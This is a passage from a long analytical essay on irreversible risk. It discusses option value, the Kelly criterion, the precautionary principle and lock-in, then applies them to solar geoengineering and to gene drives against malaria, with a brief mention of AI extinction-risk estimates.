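The second row shows that more lasting damage is enough to reverse the decision, even though the policy is unchanged. The last two rows are more surprising, because greater uncertainty about the damage is a reason to go on polluting. This happens for the same reason that the gain of 1,000 was irrelevant. Those who wait will adopt the policy anyway if the damage is high, so the benefit of waiting is the chance to save $2 billion if the damage is low.

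This may not carry over to catastrophes. Pindyck keeps the average damage at $20 throughout, but discovering that a disaster is possible would normally raise the average too. He also assumes for simplicity that damage rises in proportion to the amount of pollutant, though he says one would generally expect it to rise faster.

When the status quo is deteriorating, choosing to "wait and see" is also a commitment to whatever damage accumulates in the meantime. Irreversibility alone then favours neither acting nor waiting, and the choice depends on how large each loss would be and how long it would last.

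### Bets that somebody repeats

A loss also matters more if it prevents a person from taking the next opportunity. Suppose a gambler has $1,000, can bet at even money on a coin toss as often as she likes, and guesses right 75 per cent of the time. Every dollar she stakes returns $1.50 on average, so staking everything every time gives her the highest average wealth, about $7,600 after five bets. But she has only a 24 per cent chance of winning all five and ending up with $32,000, and otherwise she has nothing left to stake.

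In the mid-1950s John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, found the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets. For an even-money bet it is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, as *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025) sets out. This gambler should therefore stake half of what she has each time. Twenty bets are enough to show the difference:

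| Share staked each time | Average wealth after 20 bets | Median wealth after 20 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,700 | $2,500 |
| 50% (Kelly) | $87,000 | $14,000 |
| 90% | $1.7 million | $150 |
| 100% | $3.3 million | $0 |

As the stake increases, the average result keeps rising, but the median (the middle result if thousands of people played) rises at first, then falls, and eventually drops sharply. Anyone who regularly stakes more than about 84 per cent of her money will lose money in the long run, even though the game strongly favours her.

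Some people who worry about AI apply this to civilisation. They argue that society should keep betting on science and technology, because the bets are excellent on average and society recovers from the losses, such as leaded petrol. A technology that could destroy the world is different, because using it risks everything at once. Suppose a society tries ten technologies, each with an even chance of going badly. If the failures are like reactor accidents, some people die and the rest benefit from the successes. If every failure would kill everyone, the society has 1 chance in 1,024 of surviving all ten.

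Even odds are an extreme assumption. If each technology had a 1 per cent chance of ending the world, the society would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving ten of them and a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred. The chance of survival still falls with each gamble, but more slowly, and how much this matters depends on how many such gambles people take.

### Does the Kelly rule apply to civilisation?

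Economists have long objected that Kelly's rule suits only one kind of gambler, because it maximises the average logarithm of wealth and people differ in how they feel about risk. *A resource theory of gambling* (Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim, 2025) traces this objection to Paul Samuelson. Someone who values every extra dollar equally should stake the whole $1,000 every time, even though she will almost certainly end up broke.

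Arcos and colleagues try to reconcile the two camps by working out the best strategy for a limited number of bets. A gambler who insists on a better chance of reaching her target has to accept a smaller return, so how much she stakes depends on the risk of failure she will tolerate. Their answer matches the usual economic treatment of risk aversion, in which *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses value as a person gets richer. Kelly's rule is the case where *γ* = 1. At *γ* = 2, the gambler with the 75 per cent coin should stake about 27 per cent of her money instead of half. *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2017) observes that most people are more cautious than Kelly's rule implies, so the rule is, if anything, too bold for them.

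Some of Kelly's defenders deny that the logarithm has anything to do with taste. *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) argues that it comes from the arithmetic of reinvesting. Each bet multiplies a gambler's wealth, and the average logarithm gives one gambler's long-run growth rate. The ordinary average describes many gamblers playing side by side, a few of whom become extremely rich. *Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives* adds that gamblers who depart from Kelly's rule to pursue another goal will almost surely do worse by their own standard, because the extra average value comes from outcomes whose probability shrinks towards zero. But it notes that economic problems may often cover too short a time for this to matter.

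That admission matters because the defence is persuasive for an investor who makes thousands of bets and reinvests the proceeds, but humanity will decide about a particular dangerous technology once or a few times. That is too few for the results to approach the long-run growth rate.

Kelly's rule is also of little help in the case that people most want to use it for, a technology that might end the world. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any chance of losing everything, however small, counts as infinitely bad. The rule therefore gives the same score to a technology with a 1 in a million chance of ending the world, one with a 99 per cent chance, and the status quo if it carries any such chance. To compare these dangers, people have to go back to the probabilities of survival.

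The gambler can leave the casino with her money, but a civilisation that refuses a technology still faces whatever the technology would have prevented. If that includes its own destruction, refusing also risks everything. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes roughly this view in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, which he wrote while working at the AI company OpenAI. He gave the race to build generative AI about a 2 per cent chance of playing a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance of playing a central part in saving humanity. He put the risk of existential catastrophe this century well above 2 per cent even without AI, and favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

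If those two probabilities are about right, AI research doesn't change humanity's overall chance of survival, and the decision to pursue it can rest on its other benefits. But the probabilities don't show that going ahead now is better than going ahead later. A rescue that humanity needs in fifty years would still be available after a ten-year delay, but not if humanity went extinct first. Anyone who argues for speed because AI might rescue humanity therefore has to say when humanity will need rescuing.

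### The precautionary principle

The best-known rule for dealing with irreversible harm is the precautionary principle, which comes in many versions. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a strict one in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They argue that nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe global harm to public health or the environment without near-certainty that it is safe, and that those who propose it must supply the proof.

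Taleb and colleagues give two arguments about ruin, their word for unrecoverable harm. The first is that small risks of ruin add up when they are repeated. A 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin seems reasonable, but anyone who finds it reasonable once will find it reasonable again. The chance of surviving 10,000 such risks is 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving 50,000 is less than 1 per cent. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as though it were inevitable.

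Their second argument is that a permanent harm is infinite. Any chance of it, multiplied by infinity, is still infinite, so it outweighs all possible benefits, which are finite. Cost-benefit analysis therefore doesn't work, and the only sensible policy is to avoid the action or change it so that ruin is impossible.

Taleb and colleagues limit the principle to harm that can spread through a whole system. They apply it to genetically modified crops, which can cross with wild plants and which farmers grow over enormous areas, but not to small-scale nuclear power, because even a serious accident stays fairly local and engineers have studied the risks at length. They exempt selective breeding because it makes small, local changes, so a harmful variety tends to die out before it spreads. They also hold that greater doubt about scientific models calls for more caution, because it makes extreme outcomes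 more likely in both directions and no benefit makes up for ruin.

The argument from repetition is mathematically sound, and it is useful against the habit of defending each new risk as though it were the last. But it applies equally to the background hazard, which people face again every year. Someone who wants to avoid ruin may therefore have a reason to take a one-off gamble that would end that hazard.

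The argument from infinite harm is weaker. If extinction is infinitely bad, then an intervention that makes extinction from another cause less likely has an infinite benefit to weigh against its infinite harm. The claim that benefits are always finite is true of better crops and cheaper energy, but not of everything. Taleb and colleagues also treat some natural risks as practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of variations in three billion years. This is sensible, but it means they too ignore a probability when it is small enough, which is inconsistent with treating the harm as infinite.

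The long record of survival supports leaving nature alone. It is much less reassuring about engineered viruses or nuclear weapons, which have no such record, and Taleb and colleagues stress that a connected world is more fragile than before. Their case for precaution is therefore strongest when the status quo is old and stable, but people usually propose desperate measures when it is not.

### Sunstein's reply

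In *Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that demanding precaution everywhere would forbid every course of action, "including no step at all", because there are risks on all sides. His *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) makes the same point about irreversible losses. Cutting the use of fossil fuels may lead countries to build more nuclear plants, which could also do permanent damage. Spending on new power stations is itself irreversible in a sense, since a country can't recover the money.

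Calling a loss irreversible does not settle an argument by itself. Sunstein notes that every loss is irreversible if described narrowly enough, even an afternoon spent on tennis. The size of the loss matters, and so does what it would take to restore what was lost. People can regrow some forests at great expense, but they cannot bring back the dead.

Sunstein recommends a moderate form of precaution, in which regulators spend something extra to keep their options open while they learn. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes this as paying a premium to "freeze the status quo" while new information comes in. He thinks the idea supports early action on climate change, because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere so long, and that waiting to learn more makes sense only if little is lost by deferring. But when the status quo is bad, nobody may be able to freeze it. A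 patient's disease, for example, can get worse while doctors run more tests.

Environmental campaigners have replied that talk of risks on all sides can be an excuse. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* accepts that there are risks on both sides if the alternative to offshore drilling is nuclear power, but argues that saving energy would avoid some drilling with no appreciable risk. This is a good reply wherever a safer third option exists.

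Sunstein also thinks the economic account leaves something out. When people mourn the loss of a species, they usually mean that it was unique and that neither money nor anything else could replace it, not that they have lost options they might have used. He adds that being unique doesn't make something infinitely valuable. Uniqueness is a reason to describe such a loss in its own terms before deciding, but it doesn't provide a formula for weighing the last tiger against a thousand human lives.

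### Lock-in

Lock-in is a state that is very hard to leave. When it does harm, it does so by removing later choices. In Fisher's version of the forest problem, people choose whether to develop the land in each of two periods, but if they develop it in the first, they can't choose again in the second. Narain and colleagues similarly define irreversibility as a first choice that narrows the range of the second.

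Such a loss may be invisible at the time. Suppose a society can adopt one of two systems of government. The first is certain to be worth 6. The second is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing, and nobody will know which for a generation. The first is better on average, by 6 to 5. But a society that keeps the choice open can switch to the second if it proves to be worth 10 and stay with the first if it doesn't, for an average of 8. A society that commits itself forever to the first therefore gives up 2 on average, even though nobody suffers any measurable harm.

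Extinction is the most extreme case, since it removes every later choice. Other kinds of lock-in leave people alive and perhaps comfortable, like the subjects of the immortal dictator in Forethought's example. Some lock-in results from dependence rather than force. If people cool the world by reflecting sunlight, stopping may be dangerous because much of the suppressed warming would return within years, an effect researchers call termination shock.

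Lock-in is sometimes good. Nobody would want the eradication of smallpox to be easy to reverse. It can also be reasonable to give up choices if leaving them open is dangerous. Suppose a tyrant might seize power while the society above waits to learn about the second system, and would impose a permanent government worth nothing. If the chance of this is more than one in four, the open choice is worth less than 6, and the society should commit to the first system now. A bad enough baseline can therefore justify lock-in, just as it can justify not waiting for information.

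Refusing an intervention can also be hard to undo. A temporary ban may become permanent, as Bostrom warns, if it creates agencies and interests that depend on it, or if the people who knew how to build the technology retire without successors. If a country puts off a decision, another country may make it first.

Finally, keeping a choice open is worthwhile only if somebody will choose well later. The table of unreliable news also applies to unreliable decisions. If the news is perfect but governments act on it correctly only 80 per cent of the time, waiting is again worth 3.2 − *c* instead of 5 − *c*, and at 60 per cent it is worth hardly anything. People who want to preserve humanity's options are relying on later generations to choose at least somewhat better than chance.

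## Would a worsening climate justify solar geoengineering?

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. It is a hard case for the argument from a bad status quo, because the climate gets worse while people wait and the remedy could be very difficult to stop.

The best-studied method imitates volcanic eruptions. A large eruption throws sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where it forms fine sulphate particles that reflect sunlight. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, the planet cooled by roughly half a degree Celsius. Aircraft could release the same gas. In *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2010) points out that the cooling from an eruption lasts only a year or two, while geoengineers would have to keep spraying for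 decades and possibly centuries.

People already cool the planet by accident. According to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), airborne particles from human activity, such as burning fossil fuels, offset about a quarter of the warming from greenhouse gases. Reducing this air pollution therefore warms the climate.

Most of the evidence about deliberate cooling comes from computer models. The Royal Society considers the evidence robust that a globally coordinated programme could lower the average temperature and so reduce sea-level rise, wildfires and extreme rainfall. How much cooling a given amount of spraying would produce is much less certain. The carbon dioxide would stay in the air, so the oceans would keep becoming more acidic. Average rainfall would decrease more than if emissions cuts had produced the same cooling. Rainfall in some regions could change more than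 it would without spraying, and the models can't reliably predict which ones. Spraying only near the equator, or in only one hemisphere, could drastically change tropical rainfall.

It would also be hard to tell whether solar geoengineering was working. Temperatures vary so much naturally that it might take decades to detect the cooling with confidence, whereas an inoculator knew within weeks whether his patient would live. Horton (2015), in *The Emergency Framing of Solar Geoengineering*, thinks small field trials could answer many of the main questions, but he acknowledges serious doubts about whether anything short of full deployment would be a real test.

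### Research, business and bans in 2026

Nobody is yet spraying enough to cool the planet. Make Sunsets, an American startup, launches balloons of sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" for them. Mathur (2026), in *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern*, reports that the company had released about a tenth of a tonne by spring 2025, an amount the US Environmental Protection Agency called extremely small. Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026) reports that, by the company's own figures, it had $527,318 in cash on 1 December 2026, enough for about 13 months.

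Outdoor research has progressed slowly, and Harvard cancelled its best-known planned experiment, SCoPEx. Two British public agencies now fund research, and the European Union has opened a €35 million tender for work on detecting an intervention and tracing its origin. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes an October 2026 meeting in Reykjavik where more than 250 people discussed deliberate interventions in the climate. A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had signed a Non-Use Agreement calling for an end to public funding of solar geoengineering research.

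Official opinion is mostly against using solar geoengineering. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded in September 2026 that current evidence does not support it as a viable response to climate change. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) presents research finding that international law also weighs against its use. Tennessee and Florida have banned the technology. In *Defend Your Right To Natural Sunshine*, Roguski (2026) campaigns for a nationwide US ban and quotes the current federal rule, which only requires people to report geoengineering releases.

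### The lesser-evil argument

The atmospheric chemist and Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen made geoengineering a respectable subject in 2006. He called lower emissions "by far the preferred way" to deal with warming, but described the efforts so far as "grossly unsuccessful" and the hope of decisive action as "a pious wish". By Gardiner's figures, global emissions had risen by almost 30 per cent between 1990 and 2005. Gardiner sets out the resulting argument in nine steps, which come down to these:

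1. Cutting emissions is by far the best policy, but governments have made little progress and probably won't make much more.
2. If they don't, people may eventually have to choose between catastrophic climate change and geoengineering.
3. Both are bad, but geoengineering is less bad, so people in that position should choose it.
4. They will be able to choose it only if scientists start serious research soon.

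The conclusion is that research on solar geoengineering should begin now. This is more modest than the usual argument from a bad status quo, because it supports only preparation and leaves the risky step of deployment for later.

The baseline has worsened since Crutzen wrote. The Indian Express' *UNEP says 1.5°C ‘overshoot’ is now unavoidable* reports UNEP's forecast that warming will peak at about 1.8°C above pre-industrial levels even if governments fulfil all their current plans and net-zero pledges. Ifri's *Solar Radiation Management* (2026) cites a UNEP range of 2.2°C to 3.6°C for possible peak warming this century. Joshua Elliott, whose programme at the charity Renaissance Philanthropy organised the Reykjavik meeting, told Heatmap News that "we are screwed".

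But the forecasts also show that cutting emissions, the preferred remedy, would still help a great deal, even though it has failed politically so far. Staying near 1.8°C would require cutting them by 55 per cent by 2035, according to Common Dreams' *With Planet Set to Overshoot 1.5°C Threshold, Emissions Must Still Be Cut*, and each five years of delay adds at least a tenth of a degree to the peak.

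### Gardiner's objections

The argument is about what "we" should do in an emergency, and Gardiner objects that this word obscures who causes the emergency and who has to live through it. The people who fail to cut emissions are alive now, while those who would have to choose between catastrophe and geoengineering mostly belong to a later generation. If someone puts others in terrible danger through her own fault, we don't normally think that researching a risky way out for them is enough. Gardiner suggests that the present generation might also owe a large compensation fund or have to run more of the risk itself.

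Gardiner also thinks the argument leaves out other ways of preparing. Anyone who sees a child drowning in a pond should pull her out without asking how she got there, but if we expect a child to fall in, we can build a wall beforehand. Governments could fund a crash programme to make clean energy very cheap, stockpile solar panels for rapid use, or set up an international programme for climate refugees. If politics is too broken for any of these, Gardiner sees little reason to expect it to produce a sensible programme of geoengineering research.

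Research could even help cause the emergency, because politicians who believe a cheap remedy is coming may do less to cut emissions. Large projects also tend to acquire institutions and staff who want them completed.

These objections show that we can't establish a need for research just by imagining a future in which geoengineering is the lesser evil. But research could still be worthwhile. A government could fund it alongside clean energy and compensation, and most of Gardiner's alternatives would be useful even if geoengineering were never used. The effect on emissions cuts is the more serious worry, because a backup that makes the emergency more likely could do harm even if it works.

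Some defenders appeal to desperation. They argue that if the Maldives, facing rising seas, started solar geoengineering or begged a richer country to do it, no one could refuse. Gardiner (2013), in *The Desperation Argument for Geoengineering*, replies that a terrible threat is not enough, and that it also matters who governs the programme, what protection individuals have, and who compensates the people it harms. He also asks how desperate people came to be in that position. He argues that it would be horrifying to push vulnerable people so far that they feel forced to accept domination by those who endangered them.

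Another problem with using desperation to justify solar geoengineering is that the Maldives could accept a risk for its own citizens, but not for farmers elsewhere who depend on the monsoon. Inoculation in a town without smallpox raised the same problem on a much smaller scale, because inoculated people could infect others.

### The conditional defence

In *Picking Our Poison*, Freiman (2022) argues only that people ought to geoengineer if they must choose between environmental catastrophe and less harmful geoengineering.

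Gardiner doubts even this. Some acts may be so bad that a decent person would not treat them as options. Geoengineering might also harm innocent people whom climate change would have spared, and those who chose it would have to live with that. He compares them to the mother in the novel *Sophie's Choice*, whose life is ruined after the Nazis force her to give up one child to save the other, even though her choice is defensible.

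Freiman answers that nobody can reasonably call an option unthinkable before finding out how dangerous it would be to do without it. He argues that the risk of unforeseen harm doesn't rule out geoengineering either, because a changing climate will also cause unforeseen harm. The people who use it may not be to blame for the failure that made it necessary, since some of them may have campaigned for emissions cuts and lost. To address harm to innocent victims, he cites the philosopher Eric Mack's example of a person freezing to death, who may break into an empty cabin but must compensate its owner later.

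Freiman's position is the stronger one if the choice really is forced, because it would be hard to justify letting many more people die to avoid causing any deaths oneself. But the cabin is a poor model for compensation, because its owner knows who broke in and loses little that money can't replace. A farmer whose rains fail may lose her life, and scientists might need decades to establish whether the spraying was responsible.

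Freiman also questions whether geoengineering must weaken efforts to cut emissions. Countries that expect little damage from warming might cut emissions more if they feared that a more vulnerable country would otherwise start spraying. He does not claim to know which effect would be larger, and nobody has been able to observe it. His defence therefore leaves most of Gardiner's case unanswered, since that case is mainly about whether the forced choice will ever arise and how people can avoid it.

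### Should anyone wait for an emergency?

Horton thinks advocates should stop presenting geoengineering as a response to a climate emergency, because scientists have no agreed definition of one. Tipping points, at which part of the climate system shifts into a different state, are more realistic than a runaway greenhouse effect that boils the oceans, which is implausible. Scientists consider about ten tipping points plausible, including the collapse of the Greenland ice sheet. In 2015 Horton cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as finding that none was at once likely, highly damaging and abrupt. UNEP now warns of a growing risk of irreversible changes, including ice-sheet collapse, but governments still can't tell from this when to start spraying. They would need a warning they could trust before a tipping point, because cooling might come too late afterwards.

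Emergencies are also politically dangerous. Horton cites India, where the government used an "internal disturbance" to justify suspending civil rights from 1975 to 1977. Whoever had the authority to declare a climate emergency would have a great deal of power.

He prefers "peak shaving", in which countries cut emissions sharply, gradually introduce a modest amount of solar geoengineering to reduce the worst warming, and scale it back as emissions fall. With no single disaster threshold to avoid, a wider spread of outcomes is not an advantage in itself, so peak shaving has to do better on average than emissions cuts alone.

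### Termination shock

Spraying would offset warming without removing its cause. Suppose that greenhouse gases would warm the planet by 0.2°C a decade and that geoengineers spray just enough particles to keep the temperature steady. The gases would keep building up, so every decade the particles would have to offset another 0.2°C.

The particles drop out of the stratosphere within a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If spraying stops, the masked warming therefore comes back quickly. The Royal Society estimates that the climate would return close to its unmasked state in one to two decades. In this example the result would be:

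| Years of spraying before it stops | Masked warming | Warming per decade afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4°C | 0.4 to 0.6°C |
| 50 | 1.0°C | 0.7 to 1.2°C |
| 100 | 2.0°C | 1.2 to 2.2°C |

The lower warming rates are for warming that returns over twenty years after spraying stops, and the higher ones are for ten. Even the lowest rate is twice what people would have faced without spraying. Crops, forests and cities can adapt to slow changes that would devastate them if they happened suddenly, so Gardiner warns that stopping would probably be worse than never having started.

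The risk of an interruption returns every year that people depend on spraying, unlike the one-off risk of surgery. If the chance of a long interruption is 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of at least one over a century is 39 per cent. Spraying is meant to reduce one background hazard, but it creates another, and an interruption does more damage the longer the programme has worked.

### Could simple policies prevent it?

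In 2018, the geoengineering researchers Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued that "relatively simple" policies could make termination shock unlikely. McKinnon sets out their case in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique* before attacking it. They argued that temperatures would not jump as soon as spraying stopped, so countries could avoid the shock by resuming within a few months. Countries could spread the equipment around the world, keep spares and guard it as they guard power plants. Ending a programme that cooled the planet by less than 0.1°C would cause no significant shock, and countries could safely end a larger one by phasing it out over fifty years for each degree of cooling. Parker and Irvine also calculated that the world economy would have to shrink by more than 90 per cent before spraying cost the twenty largest economies over 1 per cent of their income.

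McKinnon replies that only the engineering is simple, because states and companies would have to trust one another for decades, perhaps centuries. Spreading the equipment across countries doesn't protect the programme if one country makes all the drones and another makes all the nozzles, since losing either would stop it. Spares could even make an interruption more likely, because a country with its own complete backup would gain control of the world's temperature if the shared system failed, and so would have a reason to sabotage it.

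She adds that the low cost proves little, since governments have failed for decades to take affordable steps against climate change. But the benefits of cutting emissions come slowly and go mostly to other people, whereas a government that restarted spraying would protect its own citizens within a few years. A brief breakdown therefore seems fairly easy to survive. A long war, or a bitter dispute over whether spraying had caused a drought, is much harder to plan for and could stop the programme just when countries were least able to cope with rapid warming.

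McKinnon argues that when a mistake would be catastrophic for other people, decision-makers are not entitled to assume that cooperation will succeed, though she does not claim to know that it would fail. This is a good reason to reject a programme whose safety depends on permanent cooperation, but a weaker reason to reject one small enough to end without a shock.

### Would later generations be able to stop?

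Supporters sometimes compare solar geoengineering to a painkiller, which relieves suffering while the patient treats the underlying injury. In *Solar geoengineering, delay, and addiction*, Clark (2025), a philosopher in Harvard's solar geoengineering research programme, asks what happens if the patient takes opioids so that he can keep lifting heavy boxes. Clark thinks common arguments for the technology lead to the same behaviour. If governments should use it because it lowers the cost of climate change, they should also cut emissions more slowly, because a slower shift away from fossil fuels is cheaper still as long as geoengineering masks the warming.

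In economic models, the recommended total of carbon dioxide emissions is higher when solar geoengineering is available. On Clark's reading of one model, it rises by about 600 billion tonnes, or 15 years of emissions at today's rate. Yet almost everyone in the debate says that geoengineering must not be a substitute for cutting emissions, though Clark explains that they mean different things by this. Some rule out only emissions above the level that is cheapest once geoengineering is available, while others rule out emitting more than would be right if geoengineering did not exist.

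Later generations have to keep spraying until somebody removes the extra carbon dioxide, or face termination shock. At 30 billion tonnes a year, an upper-end estimate for carbon removal, removing the additional 600 billion tonnes would take twenty years. Capturing 30 billion tonnes a year directly from the air would use about 300 exajoules of energy annually, more than half of the world's current energy consumption. Clark calls this dependence an intergenerational addiction, because fear of withdrawal would force people to spend resources they needed for schools and hospitals.

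She accepts that a slower transition has benefits, including for the poor, and she does not oppose research or rule out every use of the technology. She objects to using it as a reason for delay. A defender of the models could reply that they already weigh future costs against present ones. But the models assume a single benevolent planner, and the modellers admit to ignoring large uncertainties. A planner who allowed for the chance of an interruption would have a reason to emit less.

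Clark's argument also raises a problem for Horton's peak shaving. Once geoengineering is an ordinary part of climate policy instead of a last resort, governments can substitute it for emissions cuts, and peak shaving is temporary only if they don't.

### Is the baseline really catastrophic?

Crutzen's argument depends on climate change becoming disastrous without intervention. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* rejects that premise. Its writer, who used to support geoengineering research, points out that deaths from climate disasters have fallen sharply despite more than a century of warming, and that economic losses have fallen as a share of income. Richer societies have better buildings, warnings and medicine. Emissions are still rising, but more slowly, and he expects population growth to stop within decades.

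He therefore thinks leaders are more likely to start spraying in a "fake emergency" than a real one. Campaigners already describe the present climate as catastrophic, voters dislike expensive policies, and spraying looks cheap. In his view, spraying would then be the most plausible cause of a climate disaster, because ordinary warming is slow enough for people to adapt, while termination shock, the rapid warming that follows if spraying stops suddenly, could disrupt monsoons and cut harvests within a few years.

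The fall in deaths is good evidence that people can adapt to the warming so far, which The Straits Times' *UN says world must navigate ‘reality’ of 1.5 deg C overshoot* puts at roughly 1.4°C. It is much weaker evidence that they could adapt to 3°C. The Royal Society reports that the main global risks become high or very high above 2.5°C, and poor countries may not grow rich in time to protect themselves. But his worry about false emergencies is still valid, because leaders could declare an emergency too early even if a real one were coming.

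### Why a worse climate makes stopping harder

A bad baseline usually strengthens the case for a risky remedy. With solar geoengineering it also makes the remedy more dangerous, because more warming means more to mask. Suppose that countries want to hold warming at 1.5°C, and that they can safely end the programme at Parker and Irvine's rate of fifty years per degree:

| Peak warming without spraying | Cooling needed | Time to phase it out |
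|---|---|---|
| 1.8°C (current plans and pledges carried out) | 0.3°C | 15 years |
| 3.1°C (policies already in force) | 1.6°C | 80 years |

The first peak-warming figure is UNEP's optimistic case, and the second is an earlier UNEP estimate that the Royal Society uses. In both rows, a phase-out without carbon removal would still bring back the original warming, but more gradually.

A small programme on the 1.8°C path could probably end without a shock, but it would prevent only 0.3°C of warming, and its side effects might outweigh that. On the 3.1°C path the benefit could be very large, but countries would have to keep spraying for generations without a long interruption, and this would depend on governments that had failed to cut emissions while that was still the safer option. A worsening climate could justify solar geoengineering if emissions were already falling fast and countries had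 a credible way to remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. Without those conditions, a worse climate would increase both the benefit of starting and the harm from ever stopping.

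## Can a gene drive against malaria be tried without committing to it everywhere?

Solar geoengineering would wear off soon after people stopped spraying, but a gene drive could keep spreading on its own. A gene drive is a piece of engineered DNA that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half, so a few released animals could in principle change a whole species. Researchers hope to use one against the mosquitoes that spread malaria, either to collapse their population or to stop them carrying the parasite.

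The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, up from 598,000 in 2023 (The ICIR, *Nigeria leads as global malaria deaths rise to 610,000*). About 95 per cent of them died in Africa, and three-quarters of those were children under five. Because Africa's population grows by more than 2 per cent a year, the risk to each person hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, whereas it fell steeply between 2000 and 2015.

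Existing remedies are also becoming less effective. Of 53 countries that reported data, 48 have found mosquitoes resistant to pyrethroids, the standard insecticides on bed nets. WHO's *World malaria report 2025* (2025) identifies confirmed or suspected partial resistance to artemisinin, the basis of the main malaria drugs, in at least eight African countries. Malaria funding in 2024 was $3.9 billion against a target of $9.3 billion.

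This baseline is bad but could still improve without a gene drive. allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026) reports that the country's recorded malaria deaths fell from around 3,500 in 2024 to just under 2,000 in 2025. One year is a short period, and official counts miss most malaria deaths there (WHO's estimate for 2023 was over 16,000). But if even part of the fall is real, advocates of a gene drive have to compare the drive with what nets, vaccines and drugs would achieve by the time it was ready.

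### How a drive spreads

A mosquito carries two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and normally passes on one of them at random. A typical gene drive contains the instructions for CRISPR, a protein that cuts DNA and a guide molecule that leads it to a chosen spot. The drive sits at that spot on one chromosome. In the cells that make eggs and sperm, the protein cuts the matching spot on the other chromosome, and the cell repairs the break by copying the drive from the first. Both chromosomes then carry the drive, so every offspring inherits it.

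Suppose this copying always works, mosquitoes mate at random, and the drive does them no harm. A mosquito can then pass on the ordinary gene only if it received ordinary copies from both parents. If a share *q* of all gene copies are ordinary in one generation, the share in the next is *q*². A drive that starts at 1 per cent of gene copies therefore reaches, after *n* generations, a share of

$$1-0.99^{2^n}$$

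| Generations | Share of gene copies with the drive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 6 | 47% |
| 8 | 92% |
| 10 | over 99.9% |

An ordinary harmless gene would stay at about 1 per cent. A mosquito generation takes a few weeks, so eight generations could pass within a year. Releasing a tenth as many mosquitoes would hardly help to contain the drive, because it would take only three or four more generations to reach the same share.

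### Cage experiments

In 2018 scientists at Imperial College London reported a gene drive that targets *doublesex*, a gene female mosquitoes need to develop normally. A female with two copies of the drive cannot bite or lay eggs, while males stay fertile and keep spreading it. The researchers put the drive into two cages of 600 mosquitoes, starting at 12.5 per cent of gene copies. In the faster cage, no females were left after eight generations, according to TRT World's *Malaria mosquitoes wiped out with genetic tweak in lab trials*. In the other, the drive took eleven generations to reach every mosquito.

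Earlier drives had failed because mosquitoes became resistant to them. A cell sometimes repairs the cut by joining the broken ends instead of copying the other chromosome, which can leave a small mutation that stops the guide molecule from recognising the site. If the mutated gene still works, mosquitoes that carry it are immune to the drive and have more offspring than the rest, so they take over. *Doublesex* is a better target because it has barely changed in tens of millions of years, which suggests that most mutations in it stop it from working.

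The same drive later eliminated mosquitoes within a year in larger indoor cages, where insects of different ages lived together and could behave more naturally. News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* also describes a version that makes most offspring male and wiped out caged populations without producing resistance.

Resistance is much less likely to arise in a cage than in Africa. Suppose, as a made-up figure, that a working resistant mutation arises once in every ten million gene copies. A cage of 600 mosquitoes followed for ten generations would have about a 1 in 800 chance of producing one, while a wild population of 100 million would produce about twenty in every generation. Designers can reduce the risk by making the drive cut several places at once, but no cage is big enough to show that this would work across a continent.

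If mosquitoes became resistant to the drive, people could end up worse off than before its release. After several years with little malaria, they would have lost much of the partial immunity that repeated infection gives them, so if the mosquitoes came back, the new epidemics could be worse than the old ones. The same drive also wouldn't work a second time, because the mosquitoes would be resistant to it.

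### Why a small release may not stay small

A self-sustaining gene drive could spread far beyond the place where researchers released it, whereas a new drug can harm only the people who take it. In Mali, scientists who hung nets from balloons caught malaria mosquitoes up to 290 metres above the ground, and estimated that the wind could carry them as far as 300 kilometres in a night. An island would be a safer test site, though mosquitoes also travel on boats and planes.

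Spread would also ruin the experiment. To find out whether a drive reduces malaria, researchers have to compare villages that have it with villages that don't. If it works as intended, the second group will soon have it too. A drive that didn't spread because it worked badly would be easier to study, but researchers would learn little from it about one that worked well.

The possible harm to nature is hard to test for the same reason. The ETC Group, which campaigns on new technologies, warned in 2018 that removing mosquitoes could destroy food webs and change how diseases behave. Federica Bernardini, an Imperial researcher, told News Ghana that environmental studies suggest the main malaria mosquitoes are not keystone species, meaning species on which many others depend. It is also reassuring that Africa has hundreds of other kinds of mosquito for predators to eat. But the studies describe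 places that still have malaria mosquitoes, and researchers could confirm that losing them does little harm only by studying a place where they are gone.

### Drives that run out

Some designs try to make a small trial possible by separating the parts of the drive. In a split drive, the gene for the cutting protein is separate from the rest of the drive in the genome. Only half of a carrier's offspring inherit that gene, and the rest of the drive can't be copied without it. A daisy-chain drive, which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues proposed, adds more parts. The first part causes the second to be copied, and the second causes the third to be copied, but nothing copies the first.

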